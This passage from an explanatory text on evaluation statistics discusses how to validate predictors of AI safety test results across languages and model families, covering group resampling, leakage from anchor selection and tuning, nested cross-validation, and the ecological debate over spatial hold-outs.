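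Another way to get an interval is to resample by group. With five families, the analyst draws a family at random five times with replacement, averages the results, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the averages form the interval. Drawing whole families keeps related responses together, whereas drawing single responses would treat them as independent evidence. The method is crude with so few families, because there are only 126 different combinations to draw and about a third of the draws omit any given family.

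Adding the cross-lingual gaps τ improved the IRT model's prediction for every hidden family, but with only five families, this agreement is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If improvement and decline were equally likely, all five families would still change in the same direction one time in sixteen, compared with one time in 512 for ten languages.

Resampling by group gave a much wider interval in the study by Sakib and colleagues, who used each model's results in other task suites to choose the worse of two attack conditions. The choice was right in 76.9 percent of 52 cases, but those cases came from only 13 models. Treating the cases as independent would give an interval of about 65 to 88 percent, while resampling whole models gave 59.6 to 92.3 percent. The gain in attack success found was 6.6 percentage points, with an interval of −1.5 to 18.2. Gemini 3 Flash supplies most of that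 gain, and about 35 percent of resamples leave it out, which helps explain why the interval is wide and includes zero.

Even intervals based on groups may be too narrow, because the folds share fitting data. In LOFO with five families, any two folds share three of the four families used for fitting. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, showed how serious such overlap can be with ordinary random folds. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 90 observations and 1,000 features, and computed the usual interval for the prediction error. The intervals should have missed the true error 10 percent of the time but missed it 31 percent of the time. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. That factor is specific to their simulation and can't be applied to LOFO.

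Bates and colleagues also asked which error cross-validation estimates. A user wants to know the error of the predictor fitted to the data at hand. For ordinary linear regression, they proved that cross-validation is a better guide to the average error over many training sets:

E[(CV − Err_fit)²] = E[(CV − Err_avg)²] + E[Var(Err_fit | inputs)].

CV is the cross-validation estimate and Err_fit is the true error of the fitted predictor. Err_avg is the average error of predictors fitted to other training sets with the same inputs but new outcomes. The last term is the variation in true error among those predictors, which cross-validation does not reduce. The proof assumes independent observations, so it applies to model families only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a LOFO score mainly estimates how well a method of building predictors works when it is given data from a few developers. If a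 team's five developers happened to provide unusually poor training data for predicting the sixth, the team might not be able to tell from its score.

### Choices made before the split

A cross-validation score is trustworthy only if the analyst repeats every data-dependent step in each fold, because a step that has used the held-out responses can leak information about them into the predictor.

The 40 anchor prompts in the Stanford study may leak information about the held-out data. Zhang and colleagues dropped prompts with a safe rate below 5 or above 95 percent, then chose anchors that behaved alike across all ten languages. A prompt that behaves oddly only in Swahili is therefore less likely to become an anchor. A strict analyst would choose the anchors again for each fold, excluding Swahili data when Swahili is held out and Grok's responses when Grok is held out. The team describes the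 selection once and doesn't say whether it was repeated in each fold, so only the validation code can show whether it was.

Any leak through the anchors is probably small. Under LOLO, the predictor has no estimates of τ for the hidden language, whichever prompts are anchors. The choice of anchors can affect the result only by slightly changing the difficulties estimated from the other languages. Under LOFO, the anchors affect how the model divides a prompt's difficulty between its terms more than they affect the total. The rate predictors don't use anchors, so a leak would normally favour IRT and can't explain why IRT lost to the prompt-by-language rate under LOFO.

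Tuning a predictor on the hidden groups is more dangerous. Suppose an analyst tries ten settings that all have a true LOFO AUC of 0.83, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score 0.86 on average. That 0.03 gain is as large as the gap between the rate and IRT. In the router study, choosing one setting on the test data was enough to make the router appear to win at every pool size.

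A preprocessing step can leak information from the test set even if it uses no outcomes. Bhatti and Vaddina built one predictor of harmful answers from the words in each request, and took its vocabulary from all the requests, including the hidden ones. When they rebuilt the vocabulary from the training requests alone, the AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.855 under a random split and from 0.651 to 0.642 with whole categories hidden. A hidden category may have words that the training requests lack, whereas a random training set already contains most of the useful words.

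Nested cross-validation prevents leaks from tuning. To get a score for Grok, the analyst keeps Grok hidden during tuning and hides each of the other four families in turn to compare settings. The analyst then refits the predictor on all four with the best setting and scores it on Grok. For five families, this takes 20 fits for each candidate setting and five final fits. The same procedure can choose between IRT and the prompt-by-language rate. To check the code for leaks, the analyst can alter the hidden outcomes and rerun everything. If any prediction changes, the hidden outcomes have leaked into it. Bhatti and Vaddina tested their own code this way.

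### When hiding whole groups is too harsh

Ecologists have argued for years over whether group hold-outs exaggerate error. They fit models to measurements from scattered locations, then use the models to map a whole region. Because nearby places are alike, Roberts and colleagues, among others, recommend testing models on whole blocks of the map held out from fitting. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020) did this for forest biomass in central Africa, using 44 clusters of locations. The model explained 14 percent of the variance in the held-out clusters, and its typical error was 77.5 tonnes per hectare, compared with 82 for predicting the same average everywhere.

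Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied with a simulation in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, sampled 500 locations, fitted a model and predicted the rest of the map. They then compared the model's actual error with the estimate from each validation method. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the locations.

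Random folds gave nearly unbiased error estimates when the locations were evenly or randomly spread, but understated the error when the locations were clustered. Hiding whole blocks overstated the error in all three cases. A stricter method, which drops every training location within 350 kilometres of the test location, overstated it severely. Both methods test the model only far from its training data, while much of a real map lies close to some training location.

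The safety table is a similar case. If a developer's earlier models help predict its next one, LOFO measures performance on a harder task than predicting that next model. LOFO also gives the predictor less data than it will have in use, especially when Gemini is held out.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend drawing a random sample from the whole area of the map, measuring the true values there and comparing them with the predictions, rather than choosing between folds. This gives an unbiased estimate of the error no matter how similar neighbouring places are. A tester can do the same for a known set of models, prompts and languages by running a random sample of the missing combinations. The method doesn't work for developers who have yet to release a model, because testers have no models of theirs to sample.

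In a later reply, *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) accept part of the criticism but keep group hold-outs for cases that need them. They argue that the folds should be as hard as the predictions the user will make. Their preferred method measures how far each place on the map is from the nearest training location, then builds folds in which the test locations are about as far from the training data as the places on the map are. They repeated the Amazon simulation with two further cases, one with moderately uneven sampling and one in which the model had to predict a separate region. These folds gave reliable estimates in every case except the separate region.

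They also discuss weighting the validation results by how difficult the real predictions will be. Suppose 80 percent of a tester's predictions will concern developers already in the table and 20 percent new ones. Weighting the random-split and LOFO scores accordingly gives 0.918 for the full IRT model and 0.888 for the prompt-by-language rate. The rate would score higher only if more than about 61 percent of the predictions concerned new developers. A tester who knows which developers are new can instead use IRT for the familiar ones and the rate for the rest.

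For the separate region, even the matched folds and the hidden blocks gave scores that were too optimistic, because no fold differed as much from its training data as that region did. LOFO has the same limit. Each fold in the Stanford study hides one large commercial developer and fits the predictor to four others. An open-weight model that a small company had stripped of its safety training could differ from all five developers' models more than those differ from one another, and the LOFO score would then be too optimistic. Linnenbrink and colleagues advise giving predictions and accuracy figures only for places that resemble the training data about as closely as the test folds did. A safety tester could similarly compare a new model's answers to ordinary prompts with those of the known models, and not quote the LOFO score if the new model differs from them more than any hidden family differed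 from the rest.
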